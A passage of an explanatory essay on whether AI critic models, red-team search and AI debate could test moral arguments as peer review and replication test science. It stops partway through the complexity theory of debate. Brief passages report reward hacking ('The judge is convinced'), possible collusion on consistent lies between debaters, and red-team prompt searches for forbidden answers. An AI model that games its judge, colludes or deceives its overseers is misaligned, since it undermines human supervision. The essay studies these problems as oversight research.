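# Can AI Critics Test Moral Arguments the Way Hostile Experts Test Scientific Claims?

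## What does organized skepticism do for science, and why seek a substitute in ethics?

Organized skepticism is a scientific community's practice of criticizing every claim before accepting it. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in 1942 as one of four norms he thought governed scientists' conduct. Most people rely on it without noticing. Hardly anyone can check a claim about a vaccine or a distant galaxy, so a reader who believes one is mostly trusting that people with the skill and incentive to find a mistake have already looked.

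Moral philosophers have a similar practice, with journals, referees and published replies. It developed when a serious moral argument took a trained person weeks or months to write. AI systems now write such arguments in minutes, and one proposal for keeping up is to have other AI systems criticise them. Whether that could work depends on what the AI critics would have to replace.

### Merton's norm and the machinery behind it

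*The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes the values and rules that scientists feel bound by, as distinct from their technical methods. These rules were unwritten, so Merton inferred them from what scientists do and write, and from what makes them indignant. He defines universalism as judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race or standing of the person who makes it, and "communism" as common ownership of findings. Disinterestedness concerns how the institution of science controls its members' motives, whatever those motives are.

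Organized skepticism is the last of Merton's norms of science. Under it, scientists suspend judgment for a time and examine beliefs with detachment, by empirical and logical criteria. Merton gave the norm about a page and spent most of it on the trouble the norm causes. Other institutions treat some beliefs as sacred and expect uncritical respect for them. Scientists examine those beliefs anyway, and churches, governments and economic interests have resented it. Moral convictions are among the beliefs that people most readily treat as sacred, so anyone who wants to apply the norm to ethics should expect the same resentment.

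Merton thought organized scrutiny, rather than unusual honesty among scientists, explained why there seemed to be so little fraud in the history of science. He found no satisfactory evidence that scientists had more integrity than other people. But others can verify their results, fellow experts do scrutinise them, and every scientist ultimately answers to peers. Doctors and lawyers deal with clients who cannot judge the work and are easier to exploit. If scientists came to deal mainly with laypeople, Merton expected quackery and pseudo-science to follow.

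Other parts of Merton's essay explain much of how organized skepticism works. Since findings belong to everyone, a scientist can own only the credit for a discovery, and scientists compete fiercely for that credit. Merton's example is the quarrel between Newton and Leibniz over who invented the calculus. He was writing about the reward for being first, but the same competition gives scientists a reason to look for flaws in a rival's result, because a good refutation earns credit too.

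Critics also need open publication, because they can't test claims they haven't seen. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of the norm of common ownership. The chemist Henry Cavendish kept important discoveries to himself, and later readers admired his talent but faulted him for not publishing them.

Refereeing, which Merton's essay does not discuss, filters work before publication. An editor sends the manuscript to specialists, who look for errors and advise for or against publishing it. Refereeing also helps people who never read the reports. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described a journal's acceptance as evidence about evidence. A reader with no time to assess the argument can still infer that several experts thought it deserved attention.

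Replication comes after publication, when another team tests whether the result holds in new data. It is the hardest of these tests to evade by argument, because a persuasive author has no influence over what the new data show. All of these tests affect careers, because jobs and grants depend on the opinion of the same peers who do the checking.

### Why objectivity belongs to communities

Merton explained why scientists mostly behave well, while the philosopher of science Helen Longino asked why criticism should make their conclusions more objective. A common view is that objectivity lies partly in the individual. The entry *Scientific Objectivity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the idea that claims, methods, results and scientists themselves should be free from the influence of particular perspectives, value judgments and personal interests. On this view, a careful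 enough person could be objective alone.

Longino thinks scientists need criticism from others because there is a gap between data and theories. Data might show that exposure to a hormone is correlated with a certain behaviour. To treat this as evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour, a scientist has to assume that hormones regulate processes of this kind and are not by-products of them. Someone with a different background assumption could take the same data as support for a different hypothesis. Careful reasoning does not remove the problem, because people seldom state such assumptions and often do not know they hold them. A colleague who does not share the assumption is much better placed to notice it.

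So objectivity, for Longino, comes from criticism among people with different points of view, and a lone scientist cannot supply it, however scrupulous. Discussion by itself is not enough either. A thousand people with one outlook could argue all year and only "preserve and distribute one subjectivity over all others", as Longino put it in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996). She gave four conditions that a community must meet before its criticism counts as a real check:

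1. There are publicly recognised venues where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Criticism gets uptake. It is not enough to tolerate dissenters; the community's beliefs have to change over time in response to what they say.
3. Critics and the people they criticise share public standards. These oblige members to answer objections that bear on the community's aims, and excuse them from answering the rest. The standards are themselves open to criticism.
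4. Members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument among all the relevant perspectives and does not come from power or from shutting people out.

The fourth condition always allowed a specialist's word to count for more than a novice's on some matters, so Longino called it "tempered" equality in a later essay, *How Values Can Be Good for Science*. She also conceded there that an assumption that every member shares will escape criticism even in a community that meets all four conditions.

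Merton's and Longino's accounts complement each other, though they address different questions. Merton describes scientists who have reasons to criticise and cannot avoid being criticised. Longino adds that the critics must differ from one another and that somebody must act on what they find.

### How well the original works

Organized skepticism among scientists is much less reliable than its reputation suggests. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) made this widely known by reporting repeats of 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where available. While 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, only 36% of the repeats did. The effects in the repeats were on average half as large as in the originals.

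In April 2026, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues published a bigger and broader test, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers dated from 2009 to 2018 and came from 54 journals in fields from economics to education. Results replicated for 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the claims. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported, so small samples do not explain the failures.

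A failed replication can itself be mistaken, or can differ from the original in some important but unnoticed way. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success, and the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to settle whether a finding is real. Failures to replicate are usually attributed to small samples, unpublished negative results and flexible analysis rather than to fraud. Still, all the original papers had been published in journals, and a reader who took publication as a sign that a claim was sound would have been wrong far more often than Merton's account suggests.

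The papers in that study are old, and journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data. Newer figures exist for an easier test, which is whether anyone can reproduce a paper's published numbers from its own data. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) reported on 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Their paper, *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, was written for the Institute for Replication, which organises such checks. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they had to start from the raw data.

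The replications by Tyner and colleagues belonged to a larger programme called SCORE. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two teams in the programme asked people to predict which claims would replicate. By the best measure for each team, the predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time. People could therefore often spot a doubtful finding, but they seem to have had too little reason to do so. Tyner and colleagues describe a research culture that rewards novel findings and discourages the correction of errors. Brian Nosek called the 2015 project science correcting itself, but he added, in remarks reported by The Psychologist, that the volunteers would get "little individual credit", so in that respect they were acting against their own career interests.

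Checking is also slow. SCORE began in 2019, involved 865 researchers, and had completed replications for 164 papers when it published its main results in 2026. AI is beginning to speed up the more mechanical kinds of checking in science. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model over 4,452 sets of published data and code, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Moral arguments can't be checked this way because they have no data or code to rerun.

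### More arguments than readers

Philosophers already see the start of the problem in their journals. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software on nearly 12,000 philosophy papers from 2021 to 2026. He set the threshold so that the software would wrongly flag only 1% of the material from 2021 and 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot. The title gives his estimate for 2026, which covers any text that seems to have been written or edited by AI, including human arguments with machine-polished prose. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) pointed out that a different detector or threshold would give a different figure. Noichl also found that preprint servers, where authors post work without review, are increasingly clogged with AI text.

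Submissions are rising across academic publishing as well. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reported that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 manuscripts a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those receiving more than 1,500. Some of the increase may be honest research, but some plainly is not. In an editorial quoted in Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*, Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, described a batch of machine-generated papers, many with false university affiliations. He suspected that somebody was testing the journal's defences.

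An editor can reject nonsense in a minute, but a competent argument takes much longer to deal with. In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* reports that Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who submitted it, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. He compared his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" working with a doctoral student. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) recounts that the editor wanted to provoke discussion of questions such as how prominently authors should disclose their use of AI. The article did provoke discussion, and later that month the journal banned AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides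 to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

Philosophers can still handle an estimated 12%, much of which may be editing help. The worry is about where this leads, because writing a passable argument now takes almost no effort, while reading one properly takes nearly as much as before. Some referees have responded by using AI to write their reports, which Weinberg (2026) listed in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* among the changes already under way. Philosophy is therefore starting to receive AI criticism whether or not anyone has established that the criticism is any good.

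A ban protects only one journal's pages, while AI systems also give moral arguments directly to the people who ask for them, with no editor or referee to check them. Like Merton's lay clients, these readers cannot easily tell a sound argument from a fluent one. They also lack a safeguard that Merton thought helped the public to trust scientists, the visible success of technology based on science. A mistaken theory of what people owe to strangers can persuade readers for centuries without causing a failure as visible as the bridge collapse that a mistaken theory of metal fatigue will eventually cause. Criticism therefore has to catch more of the errors in ethics.

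### What a substitute would have to supply

The simplest AI substitute has three roles. An author model produces the moral argument being tested, and a critic model looks for flaws in it. A judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides whether the argument or an objection to it succeeds. The critic is a kind of red team, the security term for a person, group or model assigned to attack a plan, system or argument to expose its weaknesses.

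Suppose an author model argues that hospitals should allocate scarce kidneys by lottery, because every patient has an equal claim to live. A critic model might object that patients can matter equally and still have unequal claims to a particular kidney, if one would gain thirty years from it and another only two. The author model might answer that counting years discriminates against the old. The judge then has to decide whether the original argument survives the objection, without an experiment to settle the question.

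Setting up three roles is easy, but getting from them what science gets from its critics is harder. The mechanisms described above suggest five requirements for doing so.

The critics must be competent enough to find the flaws that matter in the sophisticated arguments they face. Scientists meet this requirement by training for years and sending work to specialists in the same field.

Critics need a motive to use their ability to spot weak claims. SCORE's forecasters show that many people could pick out weak findings, but for years few had much reason to challenge them. Competition for credit gives scientists a motive, though most of the credit goes to those who make discoveries and little to those who check them.

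Independence is the third requirement. A critic that tends to make the same mistakes as the author will miss the errors that most need catching, so its approval adds little. In science, separate teams with their own reputations to protect provide this independence by collecting new data.

The fourth condition, which comes from Longino's argument, is a range of starting assumptions. This differs from independence, because two laboratories that share no staff, money or data can still both assume that hormones drive behaviour. When scientists meet this condition, they do so by letting in critics from rival schools, other disciplines and other countries, and by judging objections without regard to who raised them.

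Last, the critics need the power to change what people accept, a condition Longino calls uptake. Even a widely admired objection leaves a faulty argument in place if nobody acts on it. In science, editors can reject or retract a paper, and researchers can stop building on a result that has failed. This can take a long time. When Tyner and colleagues reported in 2026, the claims that did not replicate had been in print for eight to seventeen years.

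## What can criticism of a moral argument establish?

No experiment can refute a moral conclusion. If a hospital gave out kidneys by lottery for ten years, researchers could count how many patients lived and died, but they could not tell from the count whether the lottery was fair. A critic therefore has to examine the logic, wording, and factual claims of the argument for the lottery, and how well the argument fits with its author's and readers' other beliefs. Some flaws are as clear-cut as an error in arithmetic, but only people who share a particular moral judgment will recognize others.

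### Flaws that a critic can find

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. For example, this argument is not valid: "If a treatment will cure a patient, the hospital ought to offer it. This treatment will not cure the patient. So the hospital need not offer it." Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because the hospital may still owe the patient a treatment that relieves pain. Once somebody has written each step in a formal language, a computer can check the steps, and the result doesn't depend on any view about what hospitals owe patients. Translating the argument is harder, because people argue about ethics in ordinary prose and leave steps out.

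An argument equivocates when a word or phrase changes meaning partway through. The case for the kidney lottery may do this with "equal claim", which first means that every life matters equally and then that every patient is equally entitled to the next available organ.

Many moral arguments also rest on factual claims, and some of those are false. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, gave historical examples in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Defenders of the divine right of kings claimed that God had given monarchs a mandate. People who wanted to keep women out of a profession predicted that society would suffer if the rules changed. They also said that women did not want to join, but Shulman pointed out that a ban would then be pointless. Science can test predictions about what a reform will do, so a moral critic can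 use the full range of scientific checks on them.

Other arguments depend on a moral premise that nobody has recognised as one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives a playful example that purports to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second premise contains the moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. A hasty critic will object to the "ought" in the first premise, but that premise only reports what somebody believes. The paper's expert raters gave almost full marks to the objection about the second premise and almost no credit to the one about the first.

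A critic can also compare an argument with what its author says elsewhere. Suppose the defender of the lottery refuses to count years of life, because that discriminates against the old, but has also argued that children should get a scarce vaccine first because they have the most life ahead of them. The critic has shown that the author must drop one of these views or find a relevant difference between kidneys and vaccines, but not which of these to do. Shulman suggested testing political arguments in a similar way, by asking whether the reasoning would still look good if the people who stand to gain from it changed sides.

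A counterexample to a moral principle is a case in which the principle implies something that people find hard to accept. If every patient must have the same chance of a kidney, then a man who will die of cancer within a month must have the same chance as a woman whom the transplant would keep alive for thirty years. Most people would balk at that, but the argument's author can still accept it.

Finding an invalid step or a false statistic takes little moral judgment, but deciding whether a counterexample succeeds takes a great deal. Someone who thinks the dying man should have his chance, for example, will not think the counterexample succeeds. Authors can also repair most arguments by adding a premise, narrowing a principle or accepting an awkward result. An objection therefore seldom refutes a moral conclusion. More often it forces the author to state what else a person must believe to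 hold that conclusion, and readers may then decide that this is too much to accept.

### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

The American political philosopher John Rawls called the back-and-forth that follows a good counterexample reflective equilibrium. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes it as a process in which people repeatedly revise their principles and their judgments about cases to remove inconsistencies, until the two agree.

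A defender of the lottery might start from the principle that every patient gets the same chance. The man with cancer is a counterexample, so the defender narrows the principle to patients who would gain at least a year from a transplant. A critic then describes a seventy-year-old who would gain ten years and a twenty-year-old who would gain fifty. The defender at first feels that the younger patient should have the kidney, but decides on reflection that this feeling is a prejudice against old people, and keeps the principle. When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, no rule determines in advance which one to revise.

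*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against equating reflective equilibrium with mathematical optimisation. An optimiser looks for the best solution to a fixed objective, but in reflective equilibrium the standards themselves can be revised.

Coherence does not guarantee truth either. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* links greater coherence in language models to greater accuracy, but researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers. A person who began with racist judgments could remove every inconsistency and still have a racist morality. Someone with different starting judgments is more likely to notice the error, so Longino's demand for critics with varied assumptions matters at least as much in ethics as in biology.

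### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Many ethical questions are what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions. These have no realistically accessible ground truth (a known right answer to score a verdict against) and no widely accepted method for resolving them. People can still make progress on them by considering and debating arguments. One example is whether the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, as utilitarianism claims.

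Cooper and colleagues propose that people can judge arguments about such questions more easily, and with less dispute, than the conclusions. They think it is easier still when the argument appears alongside the claims and objections others have already made. Sometimes it also helps to rate one quality at a time, such as how central an objection is to the position it attacks.

In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob offers two objections. The first is that consequences are not all that matters. Bob might cite the trolley problem, a family of cases in which most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five, even though the number of deaths is the same. The second is that utilitarianism breaks down if the universe contains infinite well-being, because no action can then increase the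 total.

People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on much about these two objections. Both are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. If she has limited her theory to a finite world, the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant. If she has already admitted that her theory gives counterintuitive answers and explained why she accepts them, repeating that it gives such answers is a weak objection. The objection about infinity is much harder to answer, though it is less central to the theory than the trolley objection, which will always depend on intuition.

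Cooper and colleagues admit that they can offer little theoretical justification for their thesis. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and they say this is why textbooks mostly teach arguments. They also had several people rate the same objections independently and then discuss their differences. On one objection, raters who held opposite views about the conclusion came to agree closely on its strength. That is encouraging, but there were only a handful of raters, and the researchers concede that others might have disagreed more.

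One of the remaining disagreements was about whether a thought experiment was intuitively compelling, and opinions on that tend to follow opinions about the conclusion. Another was about whether the author had in effect already allowed for the objection. Context can also make an objection harder to score. One text in the collection argues that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection is that selection harms nobody, since the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. This assumes that an act is bad only if it is worse for some particular person, a view that many people find attractive but that has strange implications philosophers have discussed at length. The objection therefore looks strong to a newcomer but weaker to a specialist, and the raters did not always agree on which standard to use.

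So the thesis seems right as a claim about degree. Judging arguments removes much of the disagreement in ethics but leaves most of the disagreement that comes from conflicting intuitions.

### What survival is worth

A favourable verdict on an argument is not by itself a reason to believe its conclusion. How much the verdict counts depends on how likely the critics were to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose that half of a large batch of arguments are seriously flawed, and that a critic never rejects a sound one. If the critic catches 80% of the flawed arguments, about 83% of those that survive will be sound. If it catches only 20%, the figure is about 56%, barely above the original 50%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, but only for the kinds of error they already know how to recognise.

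An argument can also fail even though its conclusion is true, since there may be better arguments for that conclusion. Arguments for incompatible conclusions can both survive criticism. Suppose critics find nothing wrong with the argument for allocating kidneys by lottery or the argument for giving each kidney to whoever would live longest with it. If moral claims can be true or false, two sound arguments cannot contradict each other, so at least one of these must contain a mistake that everybody has missed. Surviving criticism supports a conclusion much more when the best arguments against it have faced equally determined critics and failed.

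### Would the methods of science carry over?

Shulman is optimistic that AI can make such scrutiny far more powerful. In June 2023 he discussed this with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency and his writing on AI safety, in an online thread about a podcast Shulman had appeared on. Shulman argued that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, would let society strengthen the processes that make science and prediction markets imperfectly self-correcting. These processes would become enormously cheaper and run in parallel on every kind of question, including philosophy. He listed consistency checks, cross-examination, test sets and forecasting, and expected them to produce strong agreement if they could be made to work.

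Dai answered that he had not seen the idea in enough detail to judge it, and that new ideas in this area usually fail. His main objection was that people understand how science works much better than they understand metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. The methods humans use in science and philosophy do not look much alike. He therefore found it "suspicious that the same AI-based methods happen to work equally well" for both, in a passage quoted in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*.

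Another comment in the thread suggested that science and philosophy might draw on the same talents, namely intelligence and careful thinking. Dai doubted this because cryptographers need plenty of both, yet few of those he knew of were good philosophers. He thought philosophy also required something else, perhaps good philosophical intuitions, but said he could not break it down further.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson would side with Shulman on method. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, summarises his position that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of people. If so, AI systems that can do science should be able to do philosophy. The post is closer to Dai's view. A commenter asks why, if Williamson is right, mathematics and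 science have at least rough formal models of good reasoning while philosophy has nothing remotely like them.

Of the methods on Shulman's list, consistency checks and cross-examination do not need a known answer, but test sets and forecasting do. Philosophers have used the first two since Socrates, and making them easier to use would very probably expose more invalid steps, false premises and double standards. Test sets and forecasting are what let scientists find out whether their other methods work. Dai's objection is therefore strongest against Shulman's prediction of agreement, and much weaker against the idea that easily obtained criticism would be useful.

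Dai later explained why the problem is hard to work on by comparing it, in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), with the trouble that image generators then had with hands. Anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, and developers can photograph as many real hands as they need. Good philosophy is scarce, nobody can quickly produce more of it, and it is difficult to tell whether a system has improved. In the discussion below the post, he worried that people would trust a system that only seemed to improve, and that it would then be hard to talk them out of it. When the research organisation Forethought interviewed him in June 2026, they still discussed whether people can trust AI on such questions before anyone has solved metaphilosophy.

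### Choosing methods by their record

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman proposed a way to work around the lack of known answers. Researchers would write down rules of good reasoning, have AI systems follow them, and measure how the rules affect performance on questions with knowable answers. The set of rules should be small, because a large enough set could contain the answers. The researchers would then give an AI an incentive to deceive while following the rules, and tighten the rules until the deception failed. They would also test whether the system could solve very hard problems, such as predicting quantum mechanics from what physicists knew in 1900. They would apply the rules to philosophy only after these tests.

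*Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for Forethought by Bentham's Bulldog, calls this "the Carl plan" and imagines it on a larger scale. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution". The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions or how strongly they favour simple theories. The developers would then find out which constitution does best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to the AI trained with it.

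The post acknowledges that good reasoning about checkable questions may not be good reasoning about the rest. Success in science might come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. The post replies that a superintelligence would at least lack some common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we cannot picture it. One reader who commented at Forethought wanted to ask directly whether the AIs' philosophical norms were plausible, rather than rely on the AIs' record alone. Someone replied by suggesting the addition of philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The reader pointed out that somebody would still need a way to decide which answers were right.

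The proposal has a gap where ethics needs help, because a record of success in physics, mathematics and forecasting can show that a system weighs evidence well and avoids fallacies, but not how far to trust a moral intuition. Two constitutions could be identical except that one gives great weight to the intuition against pushing a man in front of a trolley and the other gives it none. They would score the same in all three fields, because no question there depends on the difference.

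### A ladder of evaluators

In the guest post's other proposal, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to make the systems better philosophers than the graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. Graders should reward skill rather than agreement with their own views. Developers could also repeat the whole process with different AIs and put more trust in the conclusions that all the resulting systems reach.

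Using critics to test moral arguments depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, whose work many people can recognise as excellent though few could match it. One Forethought reader replied that the general claim is not at all obvious. In chess, proving that a move is the best one can take as much searching as finding it, and a moral argument may be similar if its quality depends on whether it can meet every possible objection and every reply to those objections. Graders may also admire Parfit partly because they have read decades of commentary on him, which they would not have for a new argument from a system more capable than they are.

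A second difficulty, which Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges in the post, is that greater philosophical skill might not lead everyone to the same conclusions. The ideal follower of Kant, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, might be no worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. Philosophers in each tradition could then keep improving indefinitely without ever agreeing. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is far from certain, since people do seem to have learned some philosophical truths, and puts the odds at about 60% that AIs able to answer the important moral questions correctly are possible in principle.

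A mistake by the first graders could also persist through many generations. If they slightly prefer elegant theories to messy ones, their successors will learn that preference and pass it on. No generation has an outside test that would reveal the bias, so the method would be safer for improving AI critics over a few generations than for moving beyond human judgment.

### Whether ethics belongs to humans

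The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, has explained why this lack of feedback sets ethics apart even from other subjects that are hard to check. A forecast about AI in 2030 is difficult to assess today, but researchers can score old or short-term forecasts in the meantime. They never get that kind of feedback on moral claims. They can find out how moral opinion has changed and where it has converged, but that doesn't establish whether the consensus is right.

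A reader of the guest post disagreed, arguing that moral progress generally comes from contact with the world, as progress in physics does. Evidence can make a claim more probable without proving it, and people believe that stars continue to exist beyond the edge of the observable universe because well-tested theories imply it. Experience has changed moral opinion, often by discrediting factual claims about what women or slaves could do. But evidence about people's abilities supports a conclusion about how to treat them only when combined with a premise about which abilities matter, and observation does not supply that premise.

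Carlsmith also suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to do ethics, and that how people want it done may be contingent on human psychology. For example, existing moral practice could be extended in several ways to decide whether pigs may be used in medical experiments. People may care about extending it in their own way even if no fact makes that way correct, and different people might extend their values differently. Teaching an AI to do ethics well would then be less like teaching it science and more like raising it in a culture. Carlsmith is not sure of any of this, and he sees the task as mostly continuous with getting AI to do other research that is hard to evaluate. But if what people want from ethics does depend on human psychology, an extremely clever critic could still raise objections that no human would accept after reflection.

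### What the criticism is aiming at

What criticism can establish therefore depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Even if critics removed every invalid step and false statistic from the two arguments about kidneys, one would still support a lottery and the other would support giving each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life.

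If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, at least one of these conclusions is false, even if nobody ever finds out which. Criticism is then a search for error in the ordinary sense, and agreement among critics who started from different positions is some evidence of truth. But it is evidence only if moral intuitions respond in some way to the moral facts, since otherwise critics could all agree and still be wrong.

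If there are no moral facts, neither conclusion is true, and criticism cannot bring anyone closer to a right answer. It is still useful, because a hospital has to adopt some policy, and a critic can tell its managers when theirs rests on a false statistic or contradicts their other commitments, which they will want to avoid. Once those faults are fixed, the choice between the lottery and the extra years is a matter for bargaining or a vote, and a critic who declares that one side has been refuted is overstepping.

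On a third view, what is right is what people would value under idealised conditions, for instance if they were fully informed and had thought everything through. Criticism then helps produce the answer as well as find it, because idealising people's values includes correcting their false beliefs and inconsistencies. Counterexamples also carry more weight, because people's considered reactions to cases are evidence of what they would value. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this would make ethics easier for AI, because what people would care about in other circumstances can be verified. That seems too hopeful, since nobody can put a real population through ideal reflection and record the result, and the outcome may depend on which arguments people hear first. If Carlsmith is right that people would extend their values in different ways, some might favour the lottery and others the extra years,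 without either group being mistaken. The critic would then need to say whose values it was testing the argument against.

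## How do critic models and AI debates work?

Developers can set one AI system to criticise another in three main ways. They can train a critic model to write objections for a judge, have a red-team model search for cases in which a position fails, or make two models argue against each other in a debate. All three assume that a judge can recognise a good objection that he or she would not have thought of. For moral arguments, it also matters what the judge can base a decision on once there are no more objections.

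### Training a critic to write objections

In an early example from OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Their paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, describes how the models learned by imitating criticisms written by people. Each model also learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had any flaw, rate criticisms as helpful or not, and rewrite a summary in response to a criticism. For example, one summary described the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

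People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. They also caught flaws that the summaries' human writers had planted to mislead readers 50% more often. This works because checking a criticism is easier than finding one. For example, someone who is told that a story takes place in a video game only needs to look at the story again to check.

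Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could detect that a summary was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. The models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, and the researchers found no clear sign that larger models closed this gap. A moral critic with the same gap might give an argument a low score without naming the faulty premise, so the judge would have no specific objection to assess.

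These models also had the opposite fault of criticizing even a perfect summary. The researchers therefore used a separate score to decide whether to ask for a criticism. A critic of moral arguments needs something similar, because almost any moral argument is open to some objection, and a list of ten objections is little help to the judge unless the critic can also say which of them matter.

### Searching for cases that break a position

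A red-team model looks for inputs that make its target fail. In safety testing, it might write prompts, send them to the target model, keep the ones that come closest to producing a forbidden answer, and vary those until one succeeds.

A red-team model can also test a moral principle. Suppose an author model has defended the principle that every patient must have the same chance of a kidney. The red-team model invents hundreds of patients and asks the author model to apply the principle to each. It keeps the cases with the least acceptable verdicts, then changes one detail at a time to make the verdicts even less acceptable. It can also present the same case twice with only the patient's name changed. If the verdict changes, the author model is being inconsistent, which people can recognize without having a view on how kidneys should be allocated.

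For most other cases, the search needs a way to score how unacceptable a verdict is. The scores have to come from people, or from a model that predicts people's reactions. The search will then find the highest-scoring case, which may be about patients who live for a million years. No hospital will ever face that case, and nobody's reaction to it is very reliable. A useful red team therefore has to look for realistic cases, or let the judge decide how much an unrealistic one should count.

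### The rules of debate

Debate gives the author of an argument a chance to reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the idea grew out of Christiano's attempts to break complex questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly.

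Two models, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each give an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They follow this single line of argument, rather than listing every advantage of each place, until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater who switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, is treated as having conceded.

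The game is zero-sum, so a debater can improve its chance of winning only by reducing its opponent's. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both seemed honest, but the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies. Under the original rules, each model chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments assign the sides instead.

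The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false answer has to fit with everything else the judge can check, and the opponent needs to expose only one place where it does not. If the claim is true, training should push both models towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. This would be a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither model can do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The opponent does seem to matter. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained without an opponent started writing things like "The judge is convinced".

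### From a large dispute to a small one

Debate can help with questions that are too big for the judge because the debaters can keep narrowing the dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 1,048,576 whole numbers are prime, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge cannot count them all, so Alice must also say how many primes are in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong, and Bob picks it. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice's total was right, she can answer truthfully every time and Bob cannot win.

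Irving and colleagues generalize the result using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Theorists usually count such an algorithm as practical. On its own, H can answer the problems in the class called P.

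If Alice may make one statement x about a question q, she wins when

∃x H(q, x) = 1,
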